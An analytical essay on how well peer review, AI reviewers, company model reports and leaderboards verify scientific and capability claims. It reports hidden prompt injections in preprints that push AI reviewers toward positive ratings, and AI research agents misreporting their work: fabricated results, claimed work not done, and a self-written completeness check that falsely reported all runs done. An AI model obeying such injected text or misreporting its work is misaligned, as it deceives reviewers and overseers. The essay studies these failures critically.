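In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the test. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

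| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | about 38% | about 35% |
| Acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 49% | 51% |

The chance level is what we would see if the committees drew lots. In 2021 they accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If each committee accepted papers at random at that rate, the first would accept and the second reject a paper with probability 0.227 × 0.773, or about 17.5%. The reverse is equally likely, so the total is

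2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%.

The real committees disagreed on 23%, which is nearer to 35% than to zero.

Because the conference accepts so few papers, a disagreement rate of 23% affects about half of acceptances. The two committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, for a total of 401 acceptances. Each paper they disagreed on accounts for exactly one acceptance, so 203 of the 401, or 50.6%, went to papers that the other committee had rejected. If the committees had chosen papers at random, the figure would have been 77.3%. Rejections were much more stable, since a paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other.

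The 2014 figure is less precise because it is based on so few accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also have accepted between 38% and 64% of them.

Many of the disagreements were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and their senior colleagues about the papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. When the researchers excluded cases where an area chair had marked the decision as one that could easily change, disagreement fell from 23% to 16%.

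Borderline papers account for some of the disagreement between the two committees, but not all of it. A conference with a fixed number of places has to reject some papers that are nearly as good as ones it accepts. Disagreement over these papers does little harm and doesn't prove that reviewing is a lottery. On 24 papers, however, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. They also disagreed about which papers were best. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

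One flaw in the 2021 experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement. Authors received two sets of reviews and were supposed to answer both, but for 50 papers they answered only the set with the higher scores.

### What the scores measure

Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each 2014 review score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of harshness or generosity, shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee would accept only about 62% of the papers that the first had accepted. Adding reviewers would help, though by less with each one added.

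They do not want to remove personal opinion entirely. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better that they make different ones, so that an unfashionable kind of paper is not always rejected.

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, there was a weak correlation of 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

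I would not conclude much from the zero correlation, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when only the top of a range is included. Citations also measure influence, and a false result can be very influential, as researchers in deep reinforcement learning found.

The same score can also lead to different decisions in different subjects. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score near 5, the acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest. These are the extremes of 55 topics, with six years of data combined. In 2026 alone, the typical gap between two topics was about six percentage points, which could be mostly chance if a topic had only 50 or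 so papers at that score. A joint test of all topics did find that topic had an effect, but area chairs may have had good reasons for it that the scores do not capture.

### Famous names

Reviewers who know that a paper comes from Google might trust it more than they should. In 2017 the organisers of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, tested this on 500 submissions. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see the authors' names and affiliations, and normally assigned each paper two reviewers from each group.

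Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, found that reviewers who saw authors' names were more favourable to prestigious authors. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook). For a company paper, that would raise a 25% chance of a positive review to about 41%. Reviewers who saw names also volunteered to review about a fifth fewer papers, and tended to choose those from top institutions. The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it cannot show how many final decisions would have changed.

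WSDM switched to hiding names the next year, but the analysis may overstate the bias toward companies. Good companies may write better papers, so Tomkins and colleagues had to adjust for quality. They used the average score from the two reviewers who could not see the names. Those reviewers often disagreed (the correlation between their scores was only 0.38), so their average was a poor measure of quality. If company papers really were better, the adjustment would remove only part of their advantage, and the rest would look like bias.

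Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed in simulations that this could make a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time give one more than half the time. They also objected that reviewers had chosen papers with the authors' names visible, so the two groups may not have been comparable by the time they started reading. They claimed only that the test could not establish that WSDM's reviewers were biased, not that the reviewers were unbiased.

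An experiment avoids the first problem if every reviewer reads the same paper. In 2016 the surgeon Kanu Okike and colleagues sent a made-up manuscript to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal, with two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 people who returned a review, 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. But when the *American Economic Review* randomly hid the names on some of its 1,498 papers in the late 1980s, authors at the top institutions did not do significantly worse when their names were hidden. Prestige probably helps, but how much seems to vary a lot between fields, and the WSDM figure for companies may be too high.

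AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but if a paper is online as a preprint, reviewers can find the names by searching for its title. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers anonymously whether they had deliberately looked up a paper assigned to them. At ICML, another large machine-learning conference, 36% said yes, as did 42% at EC, a smaller conference on economics and computing. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had looked may have been less willing to reply. More than a third of the papers submitted to each conference were online before reviewing ended. *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that reviewers often recognise senior authors even without a preprint.

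Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, tried to measure the effect at ICLR 2026 by comparing papers that had a preprint before reviewing began with papers that had none until after the decisions. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, but more steeply for papers with a preprint. The gap in ratings between the most and least prestigious institutions was only 0.06 to 0.19 points larger for those papers, on a scale from 0 to 10. This difference was statistically significant in two of the three ways the researchers combined the prestige of co-authors' institutions. It was largest for borderline papers, where a small change can decide the outcome.

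Authors who post preprints tend to come from more prestigious institutions, so Zhao and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. But the estimate is an average over thousands of mostly obscure preprints, and the effect could be larger for a paper about a flagship model that every reviewer would recognise.

### Mistakes planted on purpose

None of these experiments can show how often reviewers approve a false claim. Two committees can agree because both missed the same error, and a reviewer who isn't influenced by prestige can still fail to check a calculation. To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers need to know in advance what is wrong with a paper, and the simplest way is to insert the errors themselves.

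Medical journals have tested peer review several times by sending reviewers papers with deliberate flaws. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of about two weaknesses, and 16% found none. The same year, William Baxt and colleagues gave reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal a fictitious study with ten major errors. About two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

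Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They gave 607 reviewers papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

A journal uses several reviewers, so these averages understate how many errors peer review catches. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding a given error, at least one would find it 64% of the time. In practice they tend to notice the same obvious errors, so the true figure is probably lower. Reviewers can also reject a bad paper without finding everything wrong with it. In Baxt's experiment, 117 reviewers recommended rejection, 15 recommended acceptance, and most of the others asked for revisions.

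I see no reason why machine-learning conference reviewers, with several papers and a few weeks to review them, would do much better than the medical reviewers in these experiments, although the experiments are old and the fields differ. The planted errors were visible in the text, so they tested only the shallowest kind of checking. An AI conference could run its own test by adding a few deliberately flawed papers to its submissions, but this would take up scarce reviewing time, and reviewers might resent the deception.

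The 2021 NeurIPS experiment happened to show that serious problems can get past a whole committee. In some of the split decisions, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. We cannot calculate how often committees miss such problems, because nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed.

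### AI reviewers

AI systems can read a paper in minutes, and conferences short of reviewers have started to use them. AAAI, another large AI conference, had an AI system review all 22,977 submissions to its 2026 main track. A common way to evaluate such systems is to check whether their scores match those of human reviewers, but this is a poor target because human reviewers disagree so much with each other.

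Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, looked at individual criticisms instead. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, with their original human reviews, and had three AI models review the papers as first submitted. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms on whether each one was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

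| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. The limit of five criticisms per paper helped the models a little, since the human reviewers made almost nine on average and presumably included some minor points. These models are about a year old, and their successors are considerably more capable.

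The models could open a paper's code and data files, which human reviewers often don't have time to do. One model checked a chemistry program more deeply than most conference papers are ever checked. It found that the program had no protection against a numerical problem, then ran a small test that made the calculation crash.

The drawback is that AI reviewers tend to make the same criticisms. When one criticism was drawn from each of two reviews of the same paper, the two made the same point about the same part of the paper 21% of the time if both reviewers were AI models, and 3% of the time if both were human. Part of this gap arises because the models listed fewer criticisms, and two short lists are more likely to match. By my rough calculation, humans with lists as short as the models' would match about 6% of the time, so most of the gap remains. Three AI reviews are therefore much less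 useful than three independent opinions, because the other models may well miss an error that one model misses.

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI model would only slightly reduce the variety of criticisms, since a model's criticisms matched a human's about as often as a second human's did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were points that no human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Kim and colleagues concluded that AI reviewers should complement human ones. But all 82 papers had eventually been good enough to publish, so the study provides little evidence about how either kind of reviewer would handle a paper whose main claim was false.

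AI can also help people write clearer and more engaged reviews. At ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews before the authors saw them. It pointed out vague complaints, rude remarks and apparent misunderstandings of the paper. About 27% of reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which version was which usually preferred the revised one, and discussions between authors and reviewers became longer. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. The trial did not test whether reviewers caught more errors.

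AI reviewers are easy to manipulate in ways that would not work on a person. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints with instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments, hidden in white text or tiny type. In a 2024 experiment, Rui Ye and colleagues added similar hidden text to papers and raised an AI reviewer's average rating from about 5.3 to 8 out of 10. A conference can strip out hidden text, and newer models may be better at ignoring it.

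Bias toward prestigious authors and institutions is harder to remove. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer's score rose by 0.25 points on average when one added sentence said the paper came from a world-leading lab, and fell by 0.72 when the reviewer was told that the same paper came from a lesser-known institution. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues, four of five recent models rated a paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when its author was supposedly a famous researcher instead of a little-known one. The paper was identical each time, so the difference cannot reflect its quality. Conferences could easily keep names out of the prompt, but a model that can search the web may find them in the preprint.

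### What a finished manuscript hides

A reviewer who has only the paper cannot detect some false claims. If the authors ran an experiment once but say they ran it five times, the text may still be consistent. To catch this, a reviewer would need the code and the logs, which are the records a program makes as it runs.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, collected such records for papers written entirely by AI. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, each proposed a follow-up to one or more of their own papers and set out what a good one would have to do. Nine AI agents then attempted all 15 projects. The agents had the original paper, its code and data, powerful computers and no time limit, and they had to submit a finished paper with their code and logs.

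Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. In 90 cases the paper did not match the code. In 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it had not done. (Many papers had more than one of these defects.)

One agent, running Claude Fable 5, planned to test four sets of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that the experiments were complete, but based it on the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs were missing. To notice this, someone would have had to compare the plan with the schedule.

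*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the same papers, explains that a paper failed the check if it missed any one of the criteria. Requiring papers to meet only 90% of the criteria would have changed little, as 104 would still have failed.

A better reason for caution is that an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the papers. It had the code and logs and judged each paper four times, but it was also one of the nine models that wrote the papers. Its own papers did best, with four of 15 failing, which may well be because it was the strongest of the nine. Some papers by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also passed, but none by the other six models did.

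Nobody asked reviewers to judge the manuscripts without the code and logs, so the study does not show that peer reviewers would have missed 114 bad papers. We also cannot apply the failure rate to human authors, because they have reputations to lose and usually know whether they ran an experiment.

*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes tests of two systems that automate research. The systems chose easy benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success and picked the best result after seeing the scores. In a paper on this work, Ziming Luo, Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah report that an evaluator with the logs and code could detect such problems far better than one with only the finished paper.

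The same limit applies to a company's report on its own model. Referees can ask for missing details, as *Nature*'s referees did with DeepSeek's R1 model, but they depend on what the company tells them unless they can inspect its records or repeat the test.

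## Counts of what company reports contain and leave out

Several research teams have measured how much companies disclose by checking company documents against a fixed list and counting the items they found. These counts are useful when outsiders depend on what a company chooses to tell them. The method is cheap and doesn't need the companies' permission.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

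A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that many products can run on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items about their flagship foundation models, with one point per item. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and what the company forbids. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier (OpenAI's was o3 and Anthropic's was Claude 4), so the scores are weak evidence about the companies' latest reports.

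Seven companies filled in a report on themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. On about 13 items per company, the agent found material the researchers had overlooked, and on about eight it missed material they had found. Two researchers then scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies saw their draft scores and could object or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. Most final scores were between 26 and 46, so the order of those companies may partly reflect how much effort their staff put into replying.

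The average score was 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. Writer and AI21 Labs, which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, also scored well. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group. Scores differed most on the inputs to the model, where IBM earned all 34 points and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each.

IBM's score shows that a company can publish this information and still sell models. But IBM probably had less to lose by describing its methods, since it was not competing to build the most capable model and put the cost of one Granite model at only $10 million.

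The items on testing matter most to a reader who wants to check a claim:

| What the company published | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of its own tests | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Number of companies, out of 13.*

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because those results help sell the product, while risk results could invite lawsuits. This fits the first row but doesn't explain the second, since only two companies let outsiders repeat even the capability tests.

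No company published figures on contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose that a model can really solve half the problems in a test, but saw a tenth of them during training and gets all of those right. Its score will be

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55.

The report will then overstate the model's ability by five points, and a reader cannot tell from the report how much to subtract.

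The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the latest change as a decline in transparency, but they also rewrote the test. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. Some of the others became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it deliberately trained for. Stanford University (2025) noted the change in criteria when it reported the fall.

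Individual cases give better evidence of decline. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. One company that declined to submit one said its team was too busy.

The total score counts every item equally, so a company gains as much by publishing its organisation chart as by publishing its contamination figures. It can also earn points by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the firm that does. Someone who wants to know whether a capability claim can be checked will learn more from the few relevant items than from the ranking. The index itself went through peer review, and Wan and colleagues (2026) published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

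### Three reports against one standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines one subject more closely than the index, which covers many thinly. It compares three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a standard called STREAM. The standard lists what a reader needs to know about a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) for chemical and biological risk.

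STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which leaves 23 to count. For most of the tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed the judgements, occasionally voted to settle a disagreement, and sent the results to the companies for comment. McCaslin was also first author of the standard. The researchers admit that some of their judgements were subjective.

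Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one test in the reports, and eight of those were met fully. No single test met nearly as many. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, the best in the o3 report met 11 of 20, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The totals differ because not every criterion applies to every test. A company could improve its report a good deal by copying what its rivals already do.

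There were seven criteria that no report met. No report gave an example question or fully described how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance. None stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion, and Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the Fable 5.2 card a year and a half later.

These were among the most detailed reports of their time. Some other companies published nothing about chemical and biological tests, or too little to compare. Reed and colleagues also left out experiments with human participants and attempts to break the model's safeguards, which STREAM did not yet cover. The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed.

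### One missing explanation

One test in the o3 report shows how much a small omission can matter. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the nonprofit SecureBio, has questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI gave it to o3 and the older model o1, and both scored 59%. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at solving practical virology problems.

OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. With five options, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time on the easier version and about 3% of the time on the harder one, which has 31 possible combinations. Ruling out a few options also helps a model much more on the easier version, and two models of different ability may both score close to the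 highest score achievable in practice on that version.

When SecureBio tested both models on the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, so the new model had improved after all. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but it did not explain that this format was easier or that it might hide a difference between the models, which readers needed to know to interpret the 59%.

The omission has an innocent explanation, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. OpenAI clearly explained in the same report how it had changed the format of another test.

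Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Readers could see that the model had improved, but they couldn't tell whether it was still a poor assistant or already better than a specialist. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

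### What a gap can mean

A checklist would give these omissions the same mark as a bad test result that the company buried. A count of gaps doesn't show whether the company hid a bad result, never ran the test, was protecting a trade secret or made an oversight. SecureBio had to run a new test to show what the o3 result had obscured.

In both examples above, the missing context would have made the model look more capable in a dangerous subject. Reed and colleagues picked these examples to show why their criteria matter, so they don't establish a general pattern.

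Scoring rules can also make it look as if a company left out results that it published. Wan and colleagues gave four companies a point for publishing risk results, but not Google, although its Gemini report contained the biological tests that Reed and colleagues examined. To earn the point, companies had to publish the results when they released the model, so Google may have lost it because its report was late.

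Reports by independent testers have gaps too. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports did fairly well on describing what the testers had examined, averaging 1.25. They did worst on describing how the testers were chosen and paid, averaging 0.15, with 17 of the 20 scoring zero, including all those from METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

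Readers need this information to judge whether an evaluator had a reason to be lenient, but its absence doesn't mean that anyone softened the findings. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly a report described the testing, so a report could get full marks for the item on independent review by stating that it had none and justifying that.

### What companies study, and how much they publish

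Other counts cover research papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The researchers divided credit for each paper by its authors' employers, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for the company. This gave the companies 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

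They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in real use, such as "hospital", "misinformation", "persuasive" and "hallucinations". Only 67 of the company papers (about 4%) matched. The gap looked worst in some of the most sensitive areas. University papers outnumbered company papers by a little over two to one overall, but almost six to one in medicine. Only six company papers dealt with how AI can influence people's behaviour.

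The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative-AI papers, most of which are not about safety. A paper on a faster way to train models, for example, counts towards the other 96%. Many readers will nonetheless take the 4% to mean that companies hardly ever study what their products do to real people. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a blog post by the same team, encourages this misreading by saying that 96% of company "safety" outputs stop before deployment.

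The keywords are also a crude measure of real use. A laboratory test of how often a model makes up facts counts because it matches "hallucinations", even if no customer was involved, while a study of how thousands of office workers use a chatbot might not match any keyword. Strauss and colleagues also used two AI models to sort the papers about testing and evaluation. The models classified between 15% and 35% of these papers as dealing substantively with what happens after deployment, but could not classify many others. The researchers excluded system cards, where companies publish some of their findings about misuse and persuasion.

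The universities' share was only 6%, so commercial motives probably don't explain the whole gap. University researchers have no product to protect, but they usually can't see records of how people use one. Companies have those records, so it is suspicious that their share was two percentage points lower, but such a small difference in a keyword search is weak evidence that anyone held research back. Staff accounts of blocked papers are more direct evidence.

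Companies build nearly all of the leading AI models but publish a small share of AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies built 87 on their own, universities built one, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. Companies produced 11.5% of the AI publications in 2024 whose authors' affiliations were known.

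Company papers are cited far more than that share suggests. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues collected, they averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. But Stanford HAI reports that industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 for 2022 to six for 2024. The six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone appears on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five. The fall therefore shows at most that companies wrote fewer influential papers by themselves, and even that is uncertain because the rankings of recent papers change quickly as citations come in.

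### Peer-reviewed tests have gaps too

To be fair, counts of the gaps in company reports should be compared with similar counts for academic work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers accepted at six leading conferences. Companies often use published benchmarks in their own reports, so weaknesses in these papers carry over into those reports.

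The researchers started with 46,114 conference papers, narrowed them down with keywords and an AI model, and had 29 experts select and read the final set. They studied construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, if a benchmark for mathematical reasoning takes its problems from an exam that bans calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, so a high score does not show that a model can solve the same kind of problem with awkward numbers.

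Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Of those that defined the ability they tested, almost half used a definition other researchers would dispute. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

That last figure is perhaps the most alarming, because the calculation is easy. Suppose one model gets 70% on a test of 200 questions and another gets 73%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of

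√(3.2² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.5 points.

The three-point lead could easily be due to chance. If a paper reports it without an error estimate, readers may believe in an improvement that doesn't exist, and most conference reviewers evidently accept this omission.

The experts' judgements were not very consistent. Two of them separately read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, although only very large errors would turn 16% into a respectable figure.

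Bean and colleagues did not examine any benchmarks that conferences had rejected or never seen, so their review cannot show whether peer review improves benchmarks. Peer review may well weed out worse ones, but a company that uses a peer-reviewed benchmark cannot assume that someone has already established what the score means. Conference papers on benchmarks do have one important advantage over the company reports, because they usually include enough detail for an outsider to find the flaws.

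### Sponsors and results in medicine

Medical researchers have also counted how often a study's conclusion favours the company that paid for it. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials from those years. Two investigators separately extracted the data from each paper, and they judged from the abstract whether the conclusion favoured the sponsor's treatment.

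Companies paid for all or part of 409 of the trials, and the results of 364 of these (89%) favoured the sponsor. The figure was 92% when companies were the only funders and 80% when they split the cost with others. Results also favoured the sponsor more often in trials with a company employee as an author.

This does not prove that money changed the results, as Siena and colleagues acknowledge. Companies tend to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising, and successful trials attract more citations. If 60% of trials succeed and a success is twice as likely as a failure to become highly cited, 75% of the highly cited trials will be successes even if all of them are honest. The study also has no comparison group of trials without industry money, because those trials have no sponsor's product to favour.

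Other medical studies address some of these problems. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled earlier research comparing sponsored and unsponsored studies of drugs and devices, and found that the sponsored ones were about a third more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials that compared two modern antipsychotic drugs directly. Of the industry-sponsored trials, 90% favoured the sponsor's drug, and trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on who paid. Drug quality cannot explain these opposite conclusions, because two drugs cannot each be better than the other.

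Sponsors rarely need to falsify anything to get such results. Siena and colleagues point to earlier findings that the bias comes mostly from study design, such as comparing a new drug with a placebo or a weak rival, and from favourable interpretation. AI companies have the same opportunities, since they choose the benchmark, the rival models, and how much effort to put into getting good answers from each model. This is a good reason to expect sponsor effects in AI research, but the medical percentages should not be applied to AI.

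Some of the differences make AI reports less trustworthy than drug trials. Nearly all influential trials appear in a public register, and 82% of the 600 had a full protocol that anyone could read. Of the 303 trials funded only by companies, 92% had a public protocol, but only one had data that others could already use. A reader can compare the published results with the protocol and see whether the company changed its main measure during the trial. A system card comes with no such plan, so a reader cannot tell whether the company chose which tests to report after seeing the results.

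An outsider can repeat many tests of a public AI model in a few days, while repeating a drug trial takes years and thousands of patients. But the result that suits the sponsor is less obvious in AI than in drug trials, because an AI company may want a low score on a dangerous ability and can get one by not trying very hard to bring out that ability.

The antipsychotic study would be a good template for a direct test of sponsor effects in AI. Companies regularly publish tables that compare their own models with their rivals'. Researchers could collect cases where two companies each tested the same two model versions on the same benchmark, and count how often the winner depended on which company ran the test.

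## Outside re-tests of company capability claims

The most direct way to check a capability claim is to repeat the measurement. Outsiders have done this for several famous scores, and in the best-known cases they got a much lower number. The company had usually tested a different version of the model, given it more computing power or better tools, or published the best of several results. It had seldom made up its score. News outlets rarely report that a re-test confirmed a score, so we can't estimate from these cases how often companies exaggerate.

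### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it, as Contrary Research recounts, and the company LMArena later took it over. The site converts votes into scores. If we ignore ties, a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their matches:

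1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead only about 51%.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. The score belonged to an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that Meta had not released. LMArena then tested the version people could download, which ranked about 32nd.

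In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined how companies had used the site before such launches. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 unreleased variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for image tasks. They found none from academic laboratories. A company could see all its scores, publish the best and withdraw the rest, which inflates the published score through luck alone.

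To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operators pointed out in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, of about 20 points each. That is correct, but it doesn't justify the practice, because a company that enters twice and publishes the higher score benefits from this noise. The 38-point gap between the different versions was slightly too large for luck to be a likely explanation.

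LMArena had a better objection to the study's most dramatic number, a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. The researchers had chosen how much the variants differed, and that choice determined the size of the gain. Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the 100-point figure. LMArena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is about right if all the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly six points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high.

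LMArena argued that if the variants really differ, a higher score reflects a better model, and that a benchmark is meant to help companies find their best model. It added that the luck disappears as new visitors vote. But a variant can be better at winning Arena votes without being better at anything else, for instance because visitors like its tone. New votes don't correct for this, since new visitors have much the same tastes. The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one the public gets, as it did with Llama 4.

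The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, which a company can use for training. When they trained a small model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but not how much it would raise a model's rank on the real leaderboard.

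LMArena also complained that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap arose because the study counted fully open models (8.9%) separately from models with only open weights (29.7%). Together they come to 38.6%.

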